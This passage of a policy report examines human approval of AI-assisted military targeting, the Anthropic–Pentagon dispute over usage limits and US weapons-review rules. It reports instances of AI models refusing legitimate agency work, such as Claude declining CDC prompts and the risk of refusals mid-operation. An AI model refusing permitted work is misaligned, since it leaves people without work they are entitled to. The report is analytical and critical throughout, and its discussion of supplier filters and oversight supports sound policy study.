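People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of rounds. The rate was 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Switching is only a rough measure of over-reliance, because changing an answer on good advice is sensible. Still, the higher rate among people with some background gives some reason to worry that short familiarisation courses could make reviewers more trusting of AI until further training makes them more careful.

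The general public does not authorize strikes, so a later experiment repeated the task with future officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, where Samotin works, with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They compared the groups on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

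The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of those rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Only about half of the advice was wrong, however. When it was, cadets switched 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public treated tested and untested advisers almost the same. This supports showing reviewers test results, at least those with some training.

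Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably greatly overstates their distrust of the AI. The figure seems to include rounds in which the participant was already right, because the 516 rounds counted for the cadets come to almost every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in 44% of them). The same way of counting makes automation bias look milder than it would be in a targeting cell. If a cadet misidentified a plane and the AI agreed, the cadet did not switch answers, so the round did not count as bias, even though the error would go uncorrected in an actual strike.

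There are other reasons not to apply the 8.3% to real operations. The cadets were volunteers taking a survey of about 12 minutes for a little course credit. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm. It also cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference, since the cadets were better at the task to begin with. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, and a review of earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A tool that is right nine times out of ten may therefore get less scrutiny per target than the cadets' tool did.

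### What the Air Force trials measured

Since June 2025, the US Air Force has run trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Military operators work with software companies' tools on battle-management problems, such as which aircraft should attack, by which route and with what support. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that the first trial cut average decision time sevenfold (*Air Force advances AI tools*).

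In the second trial, machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people, according to Henley (2025), who writes for one of the participating Air Force units. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force Test Center's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people. It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, which means that 30% of that tool's recommendations were invalid without the change. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was less positive about the trials than the Air Force's press release.

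*Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, from the military news service DVIDS, reports that in the third trial the best systems took under a minute and 97% of their plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. If that comparison holds up, it complicates the usual assumption that a human reviewer will correct the machine's mistakes, because a reviewer whose own plans fail about half the time may well reject better ones.

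All of these figures describe how fast and how well the tools produce options, but not how often operators noticed a bad one, which is what a sign-off depends on. At 6,000 solutions an hour, or 100 a minute, nobody could have inspected each one. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported early signs of faster decisions from a related trial in May 2026, while the data analysis was still under way. Researchers collected data on operators' workload in the most recent DASH event, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The Air Force could measure how often operators catch bad options at little expense, by planting faulty plans among the good ones and counting how many the crew let through.

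### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and, days later, a US Navy fighter, killing three people in total. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of machine and human failures. The system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification went wrong, and the organisation habitually left the automatic settings on.

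ARI takes both cases from a 2017 study by John Hawley for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. In ARI's view, that made the choice between automatic and manual mode meaningless, because nobody could have understood the alert and overridden it that quickly.

The Army then added a human step. Crews kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody deliberately brought them to "ready". In the second accident, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. The system already had a target and fired automatically. According to Hawley, the director either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

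The safeguard the Army introduced after the first accident failed within days. A person with the right authority took the required step, but he didn't understand what it would do. A sign-off should have one action that means "fire" and nothing else, and crews should practise it until they know what every other setting triggers.

These two cases come from a system built on fixed rules, and people remember them because they went wrong, so they don't show how often Patriot crews were right to trust the machine. Crews can also trust the machine too little. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its crew was under extreme stress and had rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. A procedure that simply encouraged operators to distrust the screen would have made that problem worse.

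### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that flags people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, the check often amounted to confirming that the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

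The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law and Israeli orders.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the claim that operators had only seconds to decide, calling it "likely incorrect" in a footnote that relies on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

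The officers' testimony is first-hand, but it is anonymous and comes from a small group. The military's denial partly depends on what counts as an AI system that identifies people, and the footnote gives no review times. Timestamped approval records could show how long reviews took, but Israel does not appear to have released any. The accounts are also more compatible than they look, because a commander's threshold determines which names reach the reviewer, and what happens to them next depends on how much time the reviewer has. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision was how much doubt to accept, and slower reviews would have done little to change it. That decision needs a named approver and a written reason as much as any single strike does.

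### An invented example: 200 targets a day

Suppose a tool proposes 200 targets a day and misidentifies 10% of them. Reviewers then face 20 misidentified targets a day without knowing which ones.

One person spending 20 seconds on each target can review all 200 in 67 minutes. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 50 hours, which requires seven reviewers on eight-hour shifts, or nine if each works five days a week. The table shows the wrong targets that reviewers would still approve, assuming they never reject a correct one.

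| Share of wrong targets that reviewers catch | Wrong targets caught per day | Wrong targets approved per day | Wrong targets approved in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 540 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 60 |

In the first row, one approved target in 11 is wrong, hardly better than the tool without review. In the last row, it is one in 91. A cell of diligent reviewers would still approve 60 wrong targets a month, so no sign-off can make up for a poor tool at high volume. Halving the tool's error rate would halve every figure in the last three columns.

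No experiment supports matching the 20-second review with the first row and the 15-minute review with the last. Extra time helps only if the file contains something that could expose the mistake, and a reviewer who spends 15 minutes rereading the data behind the tool's error may catch very little. Reviewers also reject some correct targets. If they reject 5% of them, the force loses nine legitimate strikes a day, and commanders will notice the lost strikes much sooner than the wrong approvals.

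The number of reviewers needed grows in proportion to the number of recommendations. At Vice Admiral Whitworth's figure for Maven of 1,000 recommendations an hour, 250 reviewers would have to work at the same time if each review took 15 minutes. No force is likely to assign that many, so at such volumes it has to choose which recommendations to review properly and not act on the rest.

### Comparing the designs

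One design has the reviewer examine the raw material and record a judgment before seeing the tool's conclusion. If the two disagree, the target goes to another reviewer. Both aircraft experiments used this order, so the cadets' fairly low error rate came under favourable conditions. But neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the order helps. The design is weaker in targeting than in a survey because the tool chooses which files the reviewer sees. The reviewer therefore knows that the tool flagged a file before opening it. Mixing in files that the tool did not flag would reduce this effect but add work.

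*A second approver.* The AutoPractices Project lists review by several operators as one mechanism for human intervention. If two reviewers work independently and each catches half of the wrong targets, 5 of the 20 get through, instead of 10 with one reviewer. But independence is hard to maintain. If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature, relaxes, and catches only 10% of the remaining wrong targets, 9 get through, and the force has doubled its review workload to stop one more error a day. The second approver should therefore not know the first one's verdict, and should preferably consult a different source. A force can also reserve the second review for targets near civilians. If 40 of the 200 targets qualify, the extra reviews take 10 hours a day, and the cell needs eight reviewers instead of seven.

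*A cap on reviews per hour* would hold reviewers to a set pace. At 15 minutes per review, a reviewer can handle four targets an hour and 32 in a shift, so three reviewers could clear at most 96 of the 200. Without a cap, they would probably get through the whole list by shortening each review, and nobody above them would see the difference. With one, the commander has to find more reviewers or drop targets, and somebody has to take responsibility for that decision. The cap should count rejections as well as approvals, or staff could clear the backlog with careless rejections. Real targets will escape while they wait in the queue, which will bring pressure to waive the cap in the weeks when errors are most likely. The cap also doesn't ensure careful review, because a bored reviewer can keep to it without reading anything.

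Under *prior approval within bounds*, a commander approves an area, a period and a type of target in advance, and the system acts within those limits without asking again. Boardman and McNeish treat this as legitimate control where live supervision is impossible, for example because the enemy is jamming communications or there are more systems than people to watch them. They add pre-set responses to particular situations and criteria for aborting or disabling the system. The commander's decision then rests on a forecast of who and what will be in the area. In the example, the system would attack every wrong target that fits the description, up to all 20. That risk may be tolerable for two hours over open sea, but it is very hard to justify over a town.

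For planned strikes, the best default appears to be showing reviewers the evidence first and capping the number of reviews, with a second approver where civilians are at risk. This is a judgment based on how the designs work, since there appear to be no published trials comparing them in a targeting cell. Prior approval makes sense mainly where the alternative is no human decision at all.

### When waiting for a person costs lives

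Air and missile defence is the strongest case against individual approval. A drone flying at 50 metres a second reaches a base 20 seconds after radar detects it one kilometre away. Even the quickest reviewer in the example would still be finishing the first check when it hit, and a swarm of ten drones would need ten checks. Boardman and McNeish write that point defence, the close protection of a ship or site, may require a response too fast for live supervision. ARI wants the law to require a human decision but exempts time-critical defensive systems from its five-second rule.

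The Tornado's crew, by contrast, died because a defensive system acted faster than anyone could question it, in airspace where friendly aircraft were flying. A longer pause might have saved them, but the same pause before firing at a real missile could have let it kill the people the battery was protecting. No single delay is right for both cases, and the operator cannot tell which one they are in until it is too late.

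A commander can instead make the decision in a calmer moment before an attack, by setting when the system may fire automatically, in which directions, and at objects moving at what speed and height. Someone must also be responsible for switching it back to manual when an airliner or a friendly patrol is due to pass through. The human judgment is then in setting and changing these limits, and the five conditions apply to those decisions as they do to a strike. The officer needs the authority to change the mode, time to think about it, a source of information on friendly and civilian flights that does not depend on the battery's own radar, some idea of how often the system misidentifies aircraft, and the freedom to keep it on manual.

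Armed forces will want to stretch this exception to attacks on fleeting targets. Some of those targets come close to qualifying, such as a mobile launcher about to fire, which endangers lives in much the same way as a missile already in the air. A suspected commander who may drive away in ten minutes is different, because waiting may mean losing the chance to strike, while hitting the wrong car could kill a family.

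The exception should therefore depend on the incoming threat and the time left. ARI's exemption covers a whole class of weapon, so it applies even when operators have time to check the target, as they often do. If the radar picks up the same drone 30 kilometres away, the drone will take ten minutes to reach the base, and a person can use some of that time to find out what it is.

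## Agreeing limits on use with AI suppliers

An armed force can set its own rules for approving strikes, but it buys most of its advanced AI models from private companies, some of which want a say in how it uses them. The purchase contract determines which of the supplier's limits apply. Whether those limits work in practice also depends on where the model runs and who can monitor its use.

### How a supplier can limit use

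The simplest instrument is a usage policy, the supplier's list of what customers may not do with its model. Once a customer has accepted the policy in a contract, the supplier can respond to a breach by complaining, suing or ending the service. But it has to find out about the breach first, and none of these remedies is fast enough to stop a strike.

"Any lawful use" is a contract term that overrides such a list. It lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, and the government's own lawyers make the first judgment about what that includes. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put the term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

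Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals stay with the model wherever it is deployed, including on a classified network that the supplier cannot reach. But the model has to detect what a request is for, and a request to sort the vehicles in a photograph looks much the same whether it is for a traffic survey or an air strike. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

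A filter is software, separate from the model, that screens prompts and answers and flags or blocks some of them. Its value depends on who runs it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene while a person is using the model. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the software only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so they are useful only if somebody in government reads them.

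Hosting gives a supplier more control than any of these. If the model runs only in the supplier's cloud, the military never holds a copy, so the supplier can change its filters or cut off the service. A model hosted this way cannot steer a drone that has lost its radio link. It could still pick the targets and write the orders for a much simpler drone, so cloud hosting does not rule out autonomous attacks. A commander who relies on the model in battle will also worry that the supplier could switch it off.

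Suppliers can also send staff with security clearances to work beside the users. They can see classified work that remote staff cannot, and they know how the model tends to fail. But a few engineers cannot watch thousands of users, and secrecy rules restrict what they may tell their own employer. They can only advise unless the contract lets them stop a use.

Anthropic had little technical control over how the Pentagon used Claude. Once it had handed the model to the department or a main contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

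### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as it always had.

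The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company kept its limit on weapons because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

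The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. A limit with exceptions is also more flexible than one without. But nobody wants to negotiate with a supplier during a missile attack. If Michael's account is right, the exception procedure was poor, and the parties could have fixed it by agreeing the exceptions in advance.

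### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

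Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred all military contractors from doing business with it.

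The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. Michael had given the reasons the day before in a four-page memo, which described Claude as a black box that a hostile company might disable or alter during a war. He also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

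### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won in California and lost in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as applying to covert acts, not to an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote this one instead.

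Before the Northern District of California ruled, the government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. It had also stopped arguing that the company could interfere with a model already in service, and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, so it remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully.

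The case under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

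On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority did not require an adversary or a hostile motive, because FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent here too (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

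The majority relied in particular on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

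The rulings rest on different statutes, and neither court found that Anthropic meant harm, so they conflict less than the headlines suggested. They differ more on how much the technology should worry the Pentagon. The majority has a point about trained refusals, since people can die if a model declines a task in the middle of an operation, whatever its developer intended. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, and Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why testing would miss a hidden bias. The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers, because they train refusals into their models too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

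Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on.

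### Removing Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer told its components on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. In September the department said it had stopped using them, including in Maven. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude from defence work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The government did not always act as though it feared sabotage. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said in the California case that the designation there would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Code written by a compromised model would be an obvious way to sabotage such a system. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part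 of the Pentagon, started using Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, claimed to have secured the guarantees that Anthropic had failed to get. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, he said OpenAI would prevent unmanned killing and mass surveillance through its own usage constraints rather than contractual protections. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater". As the head of Anthropic, he was not a neutral judge, but his criticism raises the practical question of who can change the constraints once the model is in use.

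If OpenAI runs the filters and hosts the model, it can block a request, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. If the Pentagon can switch the filters off, they are closer to a default setting than a limit. Where a contract permits any lawful use, the Pentagon could treat blocking a lawful request as a breach. Altman's approach could therefore give a supplier more technical power to stop a use than Anthropic had, but a weaker contractual right to do so. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, since restrictions built into Claude were part of what made Anthropic a supply chain risk.

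Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are also on GenAI.mil, the platform for which the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions. The January order on "any lawful use" applies to every AI contract, so Google and xAI have presumably accepted the term or will have to. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power". This is consistent with other suppliers having accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Hegseth was negotiating with Anthropic and had reason to say it whether or not they had.

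### What each limit would stop

Neither Anthropic's clauses nor "any lawful use" would have restricted decision-support systems for targeting. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He said that Anthropic did not know, and that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model, and its limits did not cover decision support, even if the resulting decision was a bad one.

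Two harder cases show the differences between the instruments more clearly. In the first, the hypothetical strike-planning agent from earlier sends its orders to armed drones unless the commander objects. In the second, an agency uses a model to combine location records bought from data brokers with social media posts to build profiles of millions of Americans.

| Instrument | Drone orders that go out unless someone objects | Profiles of millions of Americans |
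|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Forbidden on most readings, but nothing blocks it | Forbidden, but nothing blocks it |
| Any lawful use | Allowed if the strikes are lawful | Allowed unless a law forbids it |
| Trained refusal | Works only if the model can tell that the orders are real and nobody has to approve them | Weak if staff split the work into small requests |
| Supplier-run filter | May catch the orders, but cannot tell how closely the commander is watching | Better, because the volume of requests is itself a sign |
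| Supplier's cloud only | Supplier can stop new orders, but cannot recall drones | Supplier can cut off the work once it notices |
| Cleared supplier staff | Can warn while engineers are setting the agent up | Can warn if they work with that agency |

These entries are estimates based on how each instrument works. The usage policy has the clearest rule but the weakest enforcement. Its wording would also cause disputes, because "autonomous" could be read to exclude an agent supervised by a commander at a screen, and "mass" has no defined threshold. A contract can define both terms. For weapons, it could adopt the test in Directive 3000.09, under which the drone arrangement is autonomous even though the commander can object.

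A contract that allows "any lawful use" keeps the law's protections, including the ban on attacking civilians, but it does not hold the Pentagon to its current policies. The defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the same contract could then permit a use that the directive forbids today. A supplier that wants today's safeguards to last would need the contract to cite the directive's 2023 text. The Pentagon would have good reason to refuse, because agreeing would mean having to ask its suppliers before updating its own rules.

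These instruments work best together. The filter's designers can use a clause that defines the forbidden use to decide what to look for, and a log that both parties can inspect gives the supplier some chance of learning about a breach. For classified work, the two sides could have the log inspected by a cleared inspector whom neither can dismiss alone. The supplier would then have evidence without being consulted during an operation.

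### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that democratically accountable officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funding, but nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If one company may refuse to support autonomous weapons on principle, another may refuse to help defend an ally whose politics its owner dislikes, and the military would have to plan around the opinions of whoever owned its suppliers at the time. Troops would also be relying on a tool whose permitted uses their own lawyers could not settle.

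The counterargument is that Anthropic was not trying to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with another company's model. Companies ordinarily decide what they sell and for what uses, and a developer may know things about its product that the customer does not. An engine maker can say its engine is unsafe above a certain temperature without claiming a veto over the air force. The argument works well for weapons, because Anthropic's case there rested on how reliable Claude was. Tests could prove the company wrong, or lead it to lift the limit as the model improved.

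Anthropic's case is weaker for surveillance. It has no special expertise in how closely a democracy should watch its citizens, and a more accurate model would make the problem worse. Its case here depends on the law having fallen behind the technology. If a few analysts could never have read and combined the records of millions of people, legislators had little reason to forbid it, so "lawful" now covers a practice that nobody debated. The natural remedy is a statute, and members of Congress have proposed some. Until one passes, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit, though it is a poor substitute for legislation.

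American law does not clearly protect a supplier that refuses certain uses. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) calls Anthropic's position principled but argues that refusing to sell something for a particular use is not in itself speech. It concedes that a language model may differ from a physical machine, because its makers build it out of expression. *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a brief by Berry, Bennett and colleagues for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices. The distinction between refusal and speech affected the outcome in Washington. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), said that the refused contract terms had prompted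 the designation, and the September ruling held that Anthropic's public advocacy had nothing to do with it. Lin, working from much the same facts, concluded that the government was punishing criticism.

The Pentagon has a better claim than its suppliers to decide what the military does, within the law. That gives it a reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easy. It does not justify cutting a company off from customers outside defence, and the government has stopped defending that part of Hegseth's order.

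### Keeping models replaceable

Switching to another supplier is only a real option if the military can do it quickly. One proposal is for the state to keep its models replaceable, so that no supplier's defaults become policy by accident. Those defaults affect much more than the two uses in dispute. If a developer trains its model to give only the most likely reading of an intelligence report, commanders will see less of the uncertainty, even though nobody in the chain of command decided that they should.

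In practice, the military would own its prompts, test files and usage records, and connect models to its systems through a common interface. It would approve at least two models for each important job and occasionally rehearse switching between them. The removal of Claude shows why this is worth paying for. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to stop using the model, and during that time it depended on a company it was describing as a threat.

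However, staff would have to test a replacement model and learn how it behaves. Two models with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes, so the error rates shown to the people who approve strikes would be out of date immediately after the switch. Keeping a second model ready roughly doubles the testing. Being able to replace a model also gives the government more bargaining power over every supplier, including one whose objection is correct. This prevents a company from setting policy by default, but the government then has to set the limits itself.

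### Documents the buyer can demand

A buyer has to know a supplier's defaults to judge them. Guidance that the Pentagon issued in October 2026 gives its contracting officers a way to ask about them, although its main purpose is to implement President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". The order requires language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty, which would be valuable in an intelligence summary whatever one thinks of the neutrality requirement.

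According to the trade publication MeriTalk, contracting officers may require a supplier's acceptable use policy, documentation of the model or system, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that seem to break the principles. Depending on the intended use and the risk, they may also ask how the developer trained and evaluated the model, and what content moderation, safeguards and other controls affect its answers. The requirements also apply to subcontractors, which matters because the Pentagon often gets a model through another company's platform, as it did with Claude.

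If the department gives a supplier written notice of an output that appears to violate the principles, the supplier has 15 business days to respond. Under the guidance, officials are to treat compliance as a material term of the contract, which gives the department contractual grounds to act against a supplier that fails to correct a violation. The response period is reasonable for a biased answer in a research tool but far too long for a fault in software that nominates targets. A unit that found such a fault would have to stop using the function before writing to the supplier.

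The same documents could have narrowed the argument over Claude. If a developer listed the tasks its model refuses and included its test results, the Pentagon could find conflicts before signing a contract and choose another model for those tasks. But components may adapt the wording to each purchase, so a hurried office could ask for very little. The documents would also omit any refusals the developer did not know about, which only a test on the military's own tasks could find.

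## Approving and testing a system before it is fielded

Approval and testing should establish whether a system can do the job the military needs, when operated by the military's own crews, before anyone relies on it. In the United States, the approval process depends on how officials classify the system. Three senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice, while a tool that recommends targets goes through ordinary software purchasing.

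### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless it fits an exception, and so does a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The exceptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode
- supervised weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
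- supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The exceptions for supervised defence cover only "materiel targets", meaning objects. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets is exempt. If its designers also let it fire by itself at people approaching a fence, it needs review, even if a supervisor can stop it.

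Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group supports them, with members from the general counsel's office, the CDAO, the operational test office and the Joint Staff, among others. Only government employees and serving personnel can join, so suppliers are excluded.

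| What the officials verify | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on engagements | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or breaks off or asks | No separate item |
| Risk to anything that is not a target | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
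| Safety and security | The design addresses failures and tampering | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough |
| Training | No separate item | Crews and commanders have training and doctrine that explain the weapon's limits |
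| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Both reviews also check the weapon against the Pentagon's AI ethical principles. The second review has no separate item on limits or on risk to bystanders, which is odd because it mostly judges evidence, while the first mostly judges plans. The directive's general testing rules cover the limits, but the officials who approve fielding don't have to confirm the results of that testing.

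Engineers on smaller programmes may also have built prototypes before the first approval is needed, because formal development starts only after the preliminary design review. Fielding is defined more strictly and covers any operational use, whatever the purchasing route, so a prototype sent to a war zone needs the second approval.

A weapon can also miss the review because nobody submits it. The service or agency that owns the weapon submits the request, and it may ask the working group whether a review is needed, but it isn't required to ask. If the owner decides that an exception applies, Pentagon purchasing guidance is supposed to make it record why. A weapon that already has approval needs a new one only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, and the directive doesn't specify how large a difference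 is substantial.

In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval and its checklist. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, but under a waiver no senior official has to look at the results before troops use the weapon. Since its 2026 edition, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy, has required the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. A Senate plan would write the senior review itself into law.

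Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by congressional researchers who knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, seven years after the directive first appeared. Asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. Perhaps the Pentagon had built few such weapons, the services had kept their designs within the exceptions, or reviews had taken place in secret. Congress may know more, since the Pentagon must now send it an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

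### Legal review of new weapons

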